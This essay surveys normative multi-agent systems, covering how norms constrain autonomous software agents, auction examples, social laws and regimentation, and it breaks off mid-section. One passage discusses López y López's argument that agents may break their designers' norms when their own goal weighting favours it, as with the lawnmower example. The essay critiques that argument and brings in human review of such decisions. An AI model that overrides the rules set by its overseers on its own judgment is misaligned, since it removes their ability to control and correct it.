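# How norms limit the autonomy of agents in open multi-agent societies

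## Open agent societies and the need for norms

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which several programs, called agents, act in one environment and affect one another. Each agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them to reach goals, without step-by-step instruction. When different owners supply the agents, the agents' goals can clash, and the system needs some way to keep them from damaging one another. One long-standing proposal is to give the agents norms, which in this field are socially backed prescriptions of what certain agents ought or ought not to bring about in certain circumstances. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) describe the underlying problem as keeping the whole system efficient while respecting its members' autonomy, meaning their capacity to choose goals and actions by their own preferences.

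For example, several firms each send an agent to bid in an online auction of surplus office equipment. Different programmers wrote these agents, and no firm can see how a rival's agent works. The software does not force the winning bidder to pay, but the auction's one norm requires payment within three days. If the winner misses that deadline, the auction house suspends it from the next auction.

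### Agents, goals and motivations

Whether the winner pays depends on what it wants, and the early literature has precise terms for this. *Social Power and Norms* (López y López, 2003), a doctoral thesis at Southampton, builds on a framework by Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno. It describes the world at any moment as a set of attributes, each a statement that affirms or denies some perceivable feature. A belief is an attribute that an agent takes to be true of itself or its surroundings. Beliefs can be false, because agents perceive only part of the world, and they last until new information contradicts them. A goal is a set of attributes that the agent wants to bring about, and the agent has satisfied it once those attributes follow logically from the current state of the world. In the auction, "our firm owns lot 12" is a goal. "No rival will bid above 900 euros" is a belief, which a rival's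 bid of 950 would contradict.

Goals alone do not explain a choice between goals. For that the framework adds motivations, preferences that determine how important each goal is to an agent. A motivation has a name and an intensity, which is a whole number that rises and falls with the agent's beliefs. The importance of a goal is the intensity of the strongest motivation behind it:

importance(goal) = max { intensity(m) : m is a motivation for the goal }

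Suppose an agent has two motivations for the goal of owning lot 12, equipping a new office (intensity 7) and reselling the surplus (intensity 4). The goal's importance is the higher of the two intensities, 7. The agent's goal of keeping cash in the bank has one motivation, staying solvent, with intensity 5, so it bids. Two days later it learns that a large customer has defaulted. The importance of keeping cash rises to 9, and the agent now has a stronger reason to keep its money than to complete the purchase. López y López notes that a sum or an average of intensities would work as well as the maximum, since her theory only needs some way to compare two goals.

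A self-interested agent acts on its own goals, or its owner's, and helps others only when it has a reason to. It usually still needs other agents, because few can reach all their goals alone. The psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi, on whose work López y López draws, traces social interaction to this dependence. He calls the dependence reciprocal when each agent relies on the other for a different goal, as when a buyer needs a seller's goods and the seller needs the buyer's money. But an autonomous agent can refuse to help, or can promise help and later withhold it. López y López's case for norms starts from the agents' need for cooperation that nobody can guarantee.

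### What makes a society open

In a closed system, the designer can know what each agent will do. López y López describes an open society as one whose members come from independent designers, need not share interests, do not know one another and might not trust one another, yet can work together. *Specifying Open Agent Systems* (Artikis and Pitt, 2008), a survey of ways to write down the rules of such systems, sets three conditions for openness. The members' internal workings are not public, the members do not necessarily share a notion of global utility (a common measure of how well the whole system is doing), and nobody can predict their behaviour and interactions in advance. An observer can therefore only infer what an agent believes or intends, and members may break the rules by choice or because of a fault.

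Many writers also require free entry and exit, and some treat it as the defining feature of an open society. Artikis and Pitt leave it out, so an auction with ten permanent bidders could still count as open under their definition. For the study of norms it is better to keep the condition, because suspension from the next auction penalizes only an agent that would otherwise return, and an agent that is free to leave may not return.

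The early work was aimed at electronic commerce, virtual organisations and temporary coalitions. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) takes the Web as its setting, because agents from different developers can find and use services there across national and legal borders. In its main scenario, a patient whose clinic is in one state wants a vaccination in another. Software may act for patients and medical staff, and it has to deal with two health systems, each with its own rules on eligibility and access to records.

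### Why built-in cooperation and central control fall short

One remedy is to build every agent so that it cooperates, which engineers have done with some success. López y López points out that in GRATE*, a framework for teams of agents, and in a similar system called InteRRaP, an agent refuses a request only when it cannot do the task or when the task clashes with something it already intends. Once it has agreed, only a physical failure stops it. She calls this benevolent cooperation, and it presupposes that one designer assigned the roles beforehand. In the auction, the bidding agents come from different firms, and each firm has every reason to send an agent that serves its own interests.

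A weaker version of the same idea would let agents keep their own goals but build them to always obey the rules. López y López grants that this solves the modelling problem, but she objects that it suits a stable world. An open society is not stable, because norms change, the other members are strangers, and an agent that belongs to two societies may face conflicting norms. The auction house would also have to persuade every firm to build its agent that way, and it could not check from outside whether they had.

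Boella and colleagues, following an earlier study by Verhagen, judge that central control gravely endangers the agents' autonomy, which matters if firms send agents to decide on their behalf. Central control is also hard to carry out. A controller would need to know each agent's abilities and goals, and Artikis and Pitt rule out that access by definition. It would also need authority over every member, and Kampik and colleagues hold that no central control over the agents is possible on the Web. The auction house can close the bidding or reject a bid, but it cannot order a firm's agent to release money from the firm's account.

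These arguments rest on the definition of an open society, so they weaken as a system becomes less open. An operator that inspects and approves every agent before admission can get a good deal of cooperation by design. A study by Davidsson and Johansson, as summarised by Boella and colleagues, similarly concludes that the more open a society is, the more it must rely on the agents' owners and designers for behaviour that follows norms, whereas in more closed societies those who run the environment may control that behaviour. Even without central direction, some authority still has to notice that the winner has not paid and suspend it.

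López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, argue that norms have long let self-interested people who do not trust each other live together in human societies, and that large and varied systems also need norms where nobody has total and direct control. The analogy is suggestive but not conclusive, because people feel guilt and indignation, which López y López concedes existing agent models cannot easily include.

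### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2012) follow the usual division of norms into obligations, permissions and prohibitions, which describe what agents must, may and should not do. An obligation requires an agent to bring about some state of affairs, such as the seller having the money by the third day. A prohibition rules a state of affairs out. An obligation to have paid by the third day is also a prohibition on still owing the money after it, so López y López gives both the same formal structure, with a negated goal for a prohibition. She reserves both terms for norms whose violation always carries a punishment, a condition that the auction norm meets.

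The meaning of permission is less settled. On the simplest reading, an agent may do whatever no norm prohibits. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross described permission as a relation between two parties. If A permits B not to do something, A has no claim that B must do it. López y López defines permission by the purpose of a particular norm. When the norm applies, it permits actions whose results contribute to the state it requires and forbids actions whose results hinder that state. In her example, a norm that everyone must be outside when the fire alarm sounds permits leaving through the emergency exit.

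The readings differ in the auction. Under her definition, the auction norm forbids the winner from emptying its account on the second day if that would hinder the payment, even though the rule is only about paying. A bid on an unrelated lot neither helps nor hinders the payment, so under her definition the norm neither permits nor forbids it, while under the simple reading the agent may bid. The simple reading is closer to ordinary speech, but her definition lets an agent work out which of its possible actions bear on a norm, which an agent needs to do when it plans ahead.

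### The three marks of a norm

López y López and colleagues name three properties that all these forms share. A norm is prescriptive because it specifies how an agent ought to behave. It is social because it applies to situations involving more than one agent. It also carries social pressure, because a norm will always conflict with the interests of some agents, and a society therefore needs acceptable ways to make them comply. The auction norm has all three properties, since it prescribes payment, involves a buyer and a seller, and is backed by the pressure of suspension.

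The third mark is the least secure, because López y López also counts "social codes" as norms. These codes, such as giving elderly passengers priority for seats on a bus, have no explicit punishment or reward. Agents follow them out of sympathy or to show that they belong. The definition is consistent only if "pressure" includes the wish to conform, which is much vaguer than a three-day deadline and a suspension.

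Even so, the three marks distinguish norms from some related concepts, such as goals. A goal belongs to an agent and reflects its motivations, whereas a norm applies to the agents it addresses whether or not they want what it requires. The winning agent may know that it ought to pay but have no goal of paying. It acquires that goal only if it accepts the norm and decides to act on it.

Conventions are harder to separate from norms, partly because usage varies. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela treats them as a kind of norm that rests on mutual belief instead of an authority's decree and that people uphold through approval and disapproval. In game theory, a pattern of behaviour can count as a norm simply because agents have settled on it. López y López reports a useful test from Ross: breaking a norm provokes a social reaction, but departing from a mere regularity does not. If most agents in the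 auction bid in multiples of ten euros and nobody objects when one bids 903, the practice is a convention in this narrower sense. Agents can keep up such a practice without pressure when each gains by doing as the others do. Payment is different because a winner that finds the same equipment cheaper elsewhere gains by backing out of the purchase.

Unlike a physical limit, a norm leaves an agent able to disobey. In a model by Yoram Moses and Moshe Tennenholtz, which Artikis and Pitt set out, each agent has in every state a set of actions that it is physically able to perform, and the rules allow only some of them. In an auction, for example, an agent cannot bid after the software has closed the bidding, but it can withhold payment even though the rules forbid this. Boella and colleagues accordingly call norms soft constraints. They quote a 1993 observation by John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa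 that designers often wrote specifications that simply ruled out illegal behaviour, and so had no way to state what should happen when it occurred.

### From built-in norms to agents that reason about them

Researchers came to this view in stages. In the early 1990s Yoav Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, restrictions on action that a designer fixes before the system runs, and in their model every agent obeys. In 1995 Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi treated a norm as something that an agent first comes to believe in and may then turn into a goal. From about 1998 several groups designed agents that decide whether to comply, at first by fairly narrow criteria such as the severity of the punishment or the probability of being caught. In *Constraining autonomy through norms* (2002), Luck, d'Inverno and López y López made the decision depend on the agent's motivations and simulated the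 effects on individual agents and whole societies. The 2003 thesis extended this into a general theory, and a symposium in April 2005 brought the scattered work together. By 2006 Boella and colleagues had included agents' freedom to decide whether to follow norms in their definition of a normative multi-agent system.

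## The argument that norms limit autonomy without removing it

How far a norm limits an agent's autonomy depends on which of the agent's decisions "autonomy" covers, and writers disagree about that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* defines it in general as an individual's capacity for self-determination or self-governance, but describes the concept as much contested beyond that. Agent researchers have not agreed on a meaning either. Verhagen, in *Autonomy and reasoning for natural and artificial agents*, finds some aspects of his field's recent work on autonomy interesting, but calls the work unsystematic and lacking in references to theories from outside the field.

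### Autonomy over means, goals and norms

Suppose a firm tells its auction agent to buy lot 12 and leaves the bidding to it. The agent can open low, wait until the last minute, or change tactics when a rival appears, but it cannot decide that the firm would do better without lot 12. It has autonomy over means only. López y López observes that some agent models give agents only this kind of autonomy. Given a goal, the agent is free to choose and revise its plan, which helps it cope with changing surroundings.

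Autonomy over goals goes further. The firm could instead give the agent two motivations, keeping the office equipped and staying solvent, and let it work out what to buy. In Luck and d'Inverno's framework, an agent generates goals once the strength of a motivation passes a threshold and drops a goal when no motivation is strong enough to sustain it. The firm's agent might form the goal of owning lot 12 when the office runs short of desks and abandon it when a large customer defaults. Luck and d'Inverno regard the ability to generate goals as the main characteristic of autonomous agents, because an agent that has it does not need anyone else's goals to act.

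An agent could choose all its purchases in this way and still lack autonomy over norms, because it pays every bill automatically under code its programmer wrote. In the late 1990s Conte, Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum described a "norm-autonomous" agent, which recognises a norm, decides whether to accept it and then decides whether to act on it. Verhagen ranked kinds of autonomy, with autonomy over plans below autonomy over goals and norm autonomy at the top. His top level demands more than Conte and her co-authors' description, since an agent there can also judge which goals are legitimate and revise its own norms. Boella and colleagues, citing Verhagen's work of 2000, likewise connect norm autonomy with norms that emerge from the agents themselves, rather than norms that a designer lays down or an institution imposes on newcomers. The argument of this literature requires only the narrower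 ability to accept or refuse norms that others have made, which a bidder can have without any power to rewrite the payment rule.

Two other uses of the word "autonomy" fit open societies poorly. One requires an agent to satisfy its goals without help, so hardly any member of an open society would be autonomous, because most members need one another. The other treats an autonomous agent as an asocial one that always puts its own goals before everyone else's. López y López rejects this second use because autonomous agents make agreements, join societies and sometimes help others without getting anything in return. On her definition, an autonomous agent also decides which goal to prefer when two conflict, and one of those goals may come from another agent or from a norm. The agent therefore decides about a norm the way it decides between any conflicting goals, by comparing their importance.

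### The four premises

The argument is scattered through López y López's thesis and the papers that she wrote with Luck and d'Inverno. Put together, it has four premises:

1. An agent is autonomous if it decides by its own motivations.
2. A norm with social pressure behind it changes the agent's reasons for acting and leaves the decision to the agent.
3. The agent therefore still chooses whether to join the society, whether to adopt the norm, whether to comply and, since the norm names a state of affairs to bring about, by what means.
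4. Predictable pressure secures enough compliance for social order.

The conclusion is that norms can keep agents within bounds while the agents remain autonomous. If the first three premises were true and the fourth false, norms would leave autonomy intact but be useless for keeping order.

Suppose the customer of lot 12's winner has defaulted, and the winner gives keeping its cash an importance of 9 and owning the lot an importance of 7. It also wants something at the next auction, with an importance of 6, but would be excluded from that auction if it didn't pay. Neither the lot nor the later purchase matters more to it than the cash, so it keeps the money and accepts the suspension. If the later purchase had an importance of 10, it would pay. The norm and the sanction are the same in both cases, so the difference in conduct comes from the agent's motivations. For this reason Luck and colleagues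 link compliance to an agent's autonomy.

López y López reports that other researchers had resolved such conflicts by requiring agents to put their social responsibilities before their own goals. She disagrees, arguing that an agent may prefer punishment to losing the chance to satisfy an important goal. She grants that this looks odd in software, since people introduce norms to avoid conflicts and breaking norms brings conflicts back. But she argues that norms also conflict with one another and with agents' goals, so a model of an autonomous agent has to include the possibility that the agent will break a norm.

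### Who chose the motivations?

An auction agent values solvency because a programmer gave it that motivation, so by some philosophical standards its decisions are not its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces moral autonomy to Kant and explains it as the ability to work out a moral law for oneself by reasoning, instead of just following other people's orders. No early agent model comes close to this. In Luck and d'Inverno's framework, each agent can be given a set of motivations to suit the kind of agent it represents.

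One response is to lower the standard for autonomy. Idskes (2016), in *A model of autonomy for artificial agents*, argues that because human beings determine the goals of artificial agents, such agents do not have to formulate and follow their own moral laws, and need only be able to take decisions autonomously. This standard is sensible for many machines, but it is too low here. If people set all the goals, the agent can choose little more than the means, and it has little basis for weighing a norm.

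A better response separates the origin of a motivation from what the agent does with it. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, whose work López y López reviews, distinguished motives that specify a goal directly from second-order motives, which generate new motives or set priorities among conflicting ones. A designer who supplies second-order motives does not necessarily know which goals the agent will have later. Moffat and Frijda compared an agent's standing concerns with the fundamental needs of a biological organism. People decide what to eat even though they do not choose to feel hungry.

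The comparison is limited because people can reflect on their desires and sometimes change them, while an auction agent cannot rewrite its motivation to stay solvent. But it shows that an agent can be autonomous in relation to one party and dependent on another. The auction agent depends wholly on the firm that built it, but the auction house did not set its motivations and cannot alter them. This relative autonomy is enough for the argument, which is about the relation between an agent and the society it joins. However, because the agent depends on the firm, the freedom a norm preserves may belong to the firm, which can go on pursuing its interests through the agent.

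A more awkward case arises if a programmer gives an agent so strong a motivation to obey rules that no other motivation ever exceeds it. The agent would decide by its own motivations, as the first premise requires, and it would obey every norm it met. It would behave exactly like an agent whose code excludes disobedience. To separate the two, the premise must also require that the agent has competing motivations that can sometimes prevail over the norm.

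### Choosing under a threat

The payment norm works partly by threat. In the theory of social power that López y López adopts, Castelfranchi describes how one agent gets another to adopt a goal by threatening a sanction. The threatened agent adopts the goal to avoid the sanction, and it must know that the other agent has the power to impose it. An auction house makes this kind of threat when it announces that non-payment will lead to suspension, and so does a robber who demands a wallet. If the robber's victim has no real choice, the winning bidder may not have one either.

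Defenders of the argument can cite López y López, who writes that punishments and rewards influence an agent's decision only if they hinder or benefit one of its goals. In her example, a mother promises her child a spinach pie for cleaning his room, which achieves nothing if the child dislikes spinach. The agent always assesses the pressure before acting on it. A passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* supports a related point about agency in general, that to act, one must initiate one's action, which requires exercising one's own power. On this view, even a reluctant payment is the payer's own act.

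But this reply applies equally to the robbery victim, who also exercises his own power when he hands over the wallet. According to the same encyclopedia entry, people who demand to govern themselves may admit that outsiders have power over them and still deny that the power is legitimate. Likewise, an individual who demands to govern part of her life regards any exercise of power over it as illegitimate unless she authorises it herself. The relevant difference between the auction house and the robber would then be that the bidder accepted the auction's rules when it registered.

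López y López distinguishes circumstantial powers from institutional ones. Circumstantial powers, such as illegal coercion, arise from what agents currently want and can do. Institutional powers, such as the power to punish legally, arise from the norms of a society and the roles in it. Agents recognise institutional powers only as long as they want to take part in the society, and they must also be able to recognise where an authority's power ends. She criticises earlier systems whose agents could recognise an authority but had no means of limiting it, because such agents are "condemned to obey forever". The auction house, for example, may suspend a winner that has not paid. If it also threatened to suspend the winner for not revealing its owner's budget, an agent that could recognise the limits of authority would see that no norm of the auction gave the house that power.

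Even when an agent has consented to a norm, the severity of the sanction affects its autonomy. If the sanction for late payment is suspension from one auction, the agent's decision still depends on its motivations. If the sanction were the confiscation of all the firm's funds, it would hinder nearly every goal the agent had, and almost any set of motivations would produce the same decision. The agent would still compare its options, but an observer could predict the result without knowing anything about the agent. The second premise therefore describes correctly how pressure works, but the freedom it protects shrinks as sanctions become more severe.

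The premise also depends on how programmers build the agent. Meneguzzi and colleagues criticise agent designs that handle norms by restricting the agent's choice of plans. They argue that these designs interfere with the agent's reasoning and so limit its autonomy more than the norms alone require. For example, a module might delete from the auction agent's memory every plan in which payment comes late. The norm alone would let the agent pay late and take the consequences, but the module removes that option before the agent can consider it.

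### What the agent still chooses

The third premise covers several choices, and an agent can lose one while keeping the rest. For instance, it may have no choice about joining a society but still be able to violate the society's rules.

The argument depends largely on joining and leaving, because these could turn the auction house's power into authority. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno argue in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies* that an agent needs to reason about norms to enter or leave a society voluntarily, since it has to weigh the norms' demands against its own goals. According to the thesis, an agent that can do this can leave a society to look for one more compatible with those goals. The ability also helps designers, who can then build an agent without knowing in advance which societies it will enter.

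A norm that specifies only a result leaves the agent free to choose how to achieve it. The payment norm requires that the seller have the money by the third day, so the winner can draw on its account, borrow from its parent company or first resell some of the equipment it already owns. A program can use this freedom if it plans the way agents do in IRMA, an early architecture for planning agents that López y López describes. An IRMA agent works with partial plans, which contain subgoals without the steps to reach them, and it chooses those steps only when the subgoal falls due. It could accept "the seller has the money" as a subgoal on the first day and decide how to raise the money on the third.

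Some norms leave agents much less choice. In the electronic institutions of Marc Esteva and colleagues, agents interact by exchanging messages under rules, and an obligation is a particular message that an agent must issue at a particular stage of a conversation. The agent can still disobey, but if it complies, it has hardly any choice about how. This part of the premise therefore holds for norms that specify a result but largely fails for norms that specify an act.

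### An auction with no competitor

The freedom to leave is of little use to an agent that has nowhere else to go. Suppose one auction house handles every sale of surplus office equipment in the country. A firm's agent may refuse to register, but then it cannot buy any of the equipment.

In the theory of social power, an agent is less dependent if many others can help it with a goal, because it can choose among them and may even get the help without giving anything in exchange. Its dependence is unilateral if it depends on a party that does not depend on it for anything. The monopoly auction house needs bidders in general but can do without any one of them. It can therefore demand a deposit, then a higher fee, then access to each firm's accounts, and a bidder will accept each new norm as long as membership remains better than exclusion.

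The lack of a competing auction makes joining less voluntary, and it also makes the consequences more serious for an agent that registers, wins and refuses to pay. A bidder suspended from the only auction is shut out of the trade, whereas it could go elsewhere if there were several.

A stronger reply is that the agent can give up the goal. The firm could buy new desks or keep its old ones, so the agent, whose goal of owning lot 12 had an importance of 7, might decide that the house's terms are not worth accepting. Refusal is then a real option, but not when the firm cannot do without what the agent is seeking, and the argument cannot rule out such cases.

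A defender could also rely on the first premise, which does not require good alternatives. A customer in a village with one shop still decides what to buy, so the monopoly does not destroy autonomy as the thesis defines it. But the reply to the objection about threats relied on voluntary entry to distinguish the auction house from a robber, and entry is weak evidence that a bidder authorised anything when it has no other market. For such a bidder, the argument shows that it makes its own decisions under the norms, but not that the norms have a legitimate claim on it. An agent that can recognise the limits of the house's authority is in a somewhat better position, but only if another body can hold the house to those limits.

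### Order without guaranteed obedience

Premise four faces a dilemma. If agents can violate norms, nobody can guarantee order. If the designers make violation impossible, which is called regimentation, the agents lose the autonomy that norms were meant to preserve.

Social order, however, does not need every agent to obey every time. For Ross, a norm exists only if members of the society fulfil it in the majority of cases. Tuomela requires only that many members fulfil it or are at least disposed to. López y López accepts that her agents' behaviour "can be expected" but "cannot be ensured". If one winner in twenty fails to pay, the auction house offers the lot to the next bidder and sellers keep coming, but they stop if half the winners fail to pay. The auction ceases to work somewhere between these rates, and the premise requires only that pressure keep violations below that point.

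The reply is weaker when a single violation does irreparable damage. If an agent destroyed the only copy of a set of medical records, no later sanction would bring it back. Designers have good reason to make that action impossible. But doing so removes only one of the agent's options, so the second half of the dilemma is also too sweeping. A society can make a few actions impossible and use norms to govern the rest.

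Pressure must also be predictable, which takes organisation. López y López objects to some earlier models that assumed the group as a whole would watch its members and punish offenders, because in practice someone must be responsible for both tasks. Until someone is, an agent that complies only under pressure has little reason to comply.

The sociologist Göran Therborn, as summarised by Boella and colleagues, calls an action normative when it comes from wanting to do the right thing, and contrasts it with action aimed at some further end. By this definition, a bidder that pays only to avoid suspension is not acting normatively. Tuomela, however, counts sanctions among the proper reasons for obeying a rule that an authority has issued. The distinction matters in practice because a bidder that wants to do the right thing still pays when the auction house's monitoring fails, while one that pays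 only to avoid suspension stops. López y López's model can represent both kinds of agent, but a society made up of the second kind would depend heavily on its monitors.

Whether pressure secures enough compliance is an empirical question, which the thesis tests by simulating societies with different mixtures of agents. According to Boella and colleagues' summary of a paper on electronic marketplaces, Hahn, Fley and Florian argue that self-interested agents that reason about compliance and choose the form of their institutions can reach almost the same qualities as a closed system.

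### How norms widen what an agent can do

Norms limit agents, but their advocates claim that they also extend what agents can achieve. According to López y López, agents act in the belief that others will follow the norms, and norms entitle some agents to require certain behaviour of others. She considers this especially valuable for less favoured agents, because a norm can make another agent responsible for satisfying their goals. In Ross's earlier analysis of the same relation between people, if A has an obligation to B to do something, B is entitled to claim that A must do it.

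The payment norm most obviously benefits the seller of lot 12, which can reserve the lot for three days and make plans for the money on the fourth. Without the norm, it would be unwise to promise the equipment to a stranger whose software it cannot inspect. The winner also benefits, although the norm binds it. Because sellers expect payment, they will accept a bid from an agent whose cash arrives only the day after tomorrow. An agent known to be free of any obligation to pay would have to pay first, and could not bid on anything it could not afford that day.

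Norms can increase how much an agent accomplishes without increasing its autonomy, which in this literature concerns who decides. A firm may even achieve more of its goals while losing autonomy, by joining a society that closely regulates each step. Not every member gains from every norm. A norm that favours sellers does little for an agent that only buys in cash. The gain also depends on the fourth premise, because a seller who reserves a lot for a winner that never pays would have done better to rely on nobody. The claim is strongest as an explanation of why a self-interested agent would accept limits. López y López and colleagues complain that earlier models left this unexplained, since they did not account for autonomous agents that pursue their own goals and still comply.

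### The lawnmower and justified violation

The best-known argument in López y López's thesis for letting agents disobey norms uses the example of a lawnmower whose norms require it to avoid lakes, to protect itself from damage. A child appears in front of the mower, which can avoid the child only by veering towards a lake. A mower that always obeyed its norms would hit the child, which is clearly worse than getting wet, so López y López concludes that agents are sometimes justified in violating norms.

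A better-written rule could have required the mower to avoid lakes unless a person was in its path, and the swerve would not have broken it. Norms in López y López's model can include such exceptions, and an agent that believes it is in an exceptional situation sets the norm aside. She treats this separately from an agent's decision to reject a norm that does apply. Exceptions work well for cases that the designer foresees, but she introduces the lawnmower to illustrate events that nobody foresaw. With an exception only for people, for example, the mower might still run over a neighbour's dog to avoid a lake.

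Tuomela's account of conflicting norms offers a principled reason for the swerve. He holds that rules issued by an authority generally override norms that rest on mutual belief, but that moral norms can override both. A moral norm against injuring people would then override the lake rule. López y López's mower has no such ranking built in. It swerves because avoiding the child is a more important goal than staying intact, and the importance of a goal comes from the mower's motivations. If its designer had given self-preservation an intensity of 9 and the avoidance of people an intensity of 8, the same procedure would have led it to hit the child. The mower needs the freedom to break the rule to avoid the child, but the outcome also depends on the designer's choice of motivations, which seemed harmless when the question was whether an auction agent decides for itself.

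The example also shows how little the model accounts for justification. The winning bidder that keeps its cash and the mower that swerves both decide by finding that a goal outweighs a norm. Most people would call the mower's violation justified and the bidder's merely convenient, because they apply a standard that other members of society could accept. Neither agent's calculation includes such a standard. An agent that can violate a rule about lakes to protect a child could therefore also violate a rule about children to finish the lawn, if it gave that goal enough weight.

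Involving people is one way to bring in such a standard. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, address conflicts between norms by having humans and machines interact. One of their central concepts is defeasibility, the idea that a norm can hold in general and still give way in a particular case. A mower that is a second away from a child has no time to consult anyone, so its owner would have to settle the priorities beforehand or review the decision afterwards.

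Review can help improve norms as well as assign blame. López y López notes that norms can conflict because an agent belongs to more than one society or because the norms are poorly designed, and that in the second case the agents can supply information for improving them. A mower that records why it entered the lake gives its owner a reason to rewrite the rule. Similarly, if the auction house found that most late payers were waiting for the same slow bank, it would have a reason to extend its deadline.

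## Norms that make actions unavailable

Social laws rule out unwanted actions before the system runs. They are stricter than an auction house's payment deadline, which leaves the winner free not to pay even if it is extended. Shoham and Tennenholtz gave a general model of social laws in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and developed it further in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995).

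The later paper mentions a plan to put about a hundred mobile robots in a building at Stanford University, with different members of the department programming them. A single programmer writing all the software would have to revise it whenever a robot joined or left. If everyone programmed freely and the robots settled conflicts as they arose, a central supervisor might get more requests than it could handle, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step. A social law avoids most of these problems. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots meet head-on, so they don't need to negotiate.

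### Social laws

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, an agent is always in some state and moves between states by acting. A constraint pairs an action with a condition, and it forbids the action in every state where the condition is true. A social law is a set of these constraints, with at most one for each action. It therefore amounts to a list of forbidden state-action pairs:

forbidden pairs = { (s, a) : the law pairs action a with a condition that is true in state s }

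A law also changes what an agent can predict. A driver who knows nothing about the other cars at a crossing has to allow for two results of turning left, a completed turn and a collision. If everyone follows the traffic rules, she can discount the collision. In the model, the possible results of an action depend on the law as well as on the state and the action. A stricter law can remove possible results but cannot add any.

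The designer then labels some states "focal", meaning that agents may need to get from any one of them to any other. A law is useful if, for every pair of focal states, an agent has a legal plan that is sure to take it from the first to the second, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. If the law is too loose, other agents can foil the plan, and if it is too strict, the agent may have no legal plan.

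### Two trains and a tunnel

A small example in Bench-Capon's *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* shows how a law can fail this test. Two trains run in opposite directions around a circular railway. They have separate tracks except in a narrow tunnel, where they crash if both are inside at once. Each train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it, or inside it, and at each step it either moves on or stands still. This gives nine joint states, and the norm has to prevent the one in which both trains are in the tunnel.

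The norm in the example gives priority to the westbound train. It forbids both trains to stand still in the tunnel, and it forbids the eastbound train to enter unless the westbound train is away. These two rules prevent a crash. But by Shoham and Tennenholtz's definition they do not make a useful law, because the westbound train may wait outside the tunnel forever, and the eastbound train can then never enter. A third rule, which forbids the westbound train to stand still while waiting, solves the problem. If both trains arrive together, the eastbound train now gets in after standing still for two steps:

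| Step | Eastbound train | Westbound train | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | waiting | waiting | eastbound: entering; westbound: standing still |
| 2 | waiting | in the tunnel | eastbound: entering; westbound: standing still |
| 3 | waiting | away | nothing |
| 4 | in the tunnel | away | eastbound: standing still |

A law can also forbid more than it needs to. At step 2 the westbound train has to leave, so in this model the eastbound train could safely enter then. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for useful laws with as few constraints as possible, because these give an agent the most flexibility to adapt its behaviour when its abilities or objectives change.

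Whether a rule is superfluous depends on how finely the model describes the world. On a real track, a train entering the tunnel as the other left would meet it at the tunnel's mouth, so the designer would need a more detailed model and a stricter law. Bench-Capon gives a similar warning about the state "away", since on a long circuit the eastbound train might be unable to see the westbound one for long periods and so could not tell whether it was allowed to enter.

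### Traffic rules for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz tested the idea on an n-by-n grid, which might represent the aisles of a warehouse. Robots receive destinations at random times and collide if they occupy the same square. Under the first traffic law, every robot moves constantly along one winding route that visits every square. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot must travel 9,999 squares to reach the one just behind it.

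The second law requires robots that can detect others one square away. The robots travel on a coarser grid of one-way lanes laid over the original grid, with neighbouring lanes running in opposite directions. The first robot to arrive at a junction goes first. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the lanes for the block that contains its destination. Inside the block, it follows a prescribed pattern of waiting and moving.

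Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law also prevents collisions. A trip that would take a lone robot t steps takes at most t + 2n steps, plus a term that becomes negligible relative to n as the grid grows. A trip of n steps can therefore take roughly three times as long as it would on an empty grid. The result holds only if there are few robots relative to the size of the grid. For larger numbers of robots, they give a more restrictive law under which a robot can reach any single destination within 4n steps.

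### Finding a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these traffic laws by hand. They also proved that it is NP-complete to find a useful law, or establish that none exists, from a description of the agents and the focal states. This means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a problem about laws. The puzzle is to make a series of statements true together, each offering three alternatives, such as "x or y or not z". Each statement becomes a step from one state to the next, and each alternative becomes an action that could take the agent across. The action for "x" works only if the law forbids the action for "not x". A law that lets the agent reach the last state therefore solves the puzzle, so finding useful laws is at least as hard as solving such puzzles.

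This result matters less than it might seem, because the designer has to find the law only once, before the system runs. The problem is also tractable in some cases, for example when an agent's state consists of separate components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component.

A more serious problem is the assumption that every programmer complies. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that some laws might be considered irrational if each agent has a different designer. Agents in an open society normally do have different designers, and the owner of the eastbound train may see no reason why it should always be the one to wait.

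### Regimentation and regulation

A society that cannot count on agents to obey its norms can use regimentation, which makes violations impossible. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot contrasted regimentation with regulation, which leaves agents able to violate a constraint but tries to ensure that they choose not to. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues consider this distinction central to the field. They argue that a constraint no agent could violate would look more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, than a norm.

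A system can make an action unavailable only if it controls that action. A bank's software can refuse any transfer that would overdraw an account, but as Noriega and colleagues point out, it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more money than he has.

Designers can turn a norm that agents are able to break into one that they are not. Suppose the auction house required every bidder to deposit money in advance. Its software could then refuse any bid above the deposit and transfer the price as soon as the bidding closed, so the winner could not avoid paying. The winner whose customer had defaulted could no longer keep its cash and accept suspension. An agent whose money would arrive two days later could no longer bid at all, so sellers would be sure of payment but have fewer buyers.

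### An auction scene, step by step

Electronic institutions are the best-known systems built on regimentation. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues) describes them as a computational counterpart of the conventional institutions that coordinate people. One model for them was the Spanish fish market, where fishermen sell through an auction house rather than directly to their customers.

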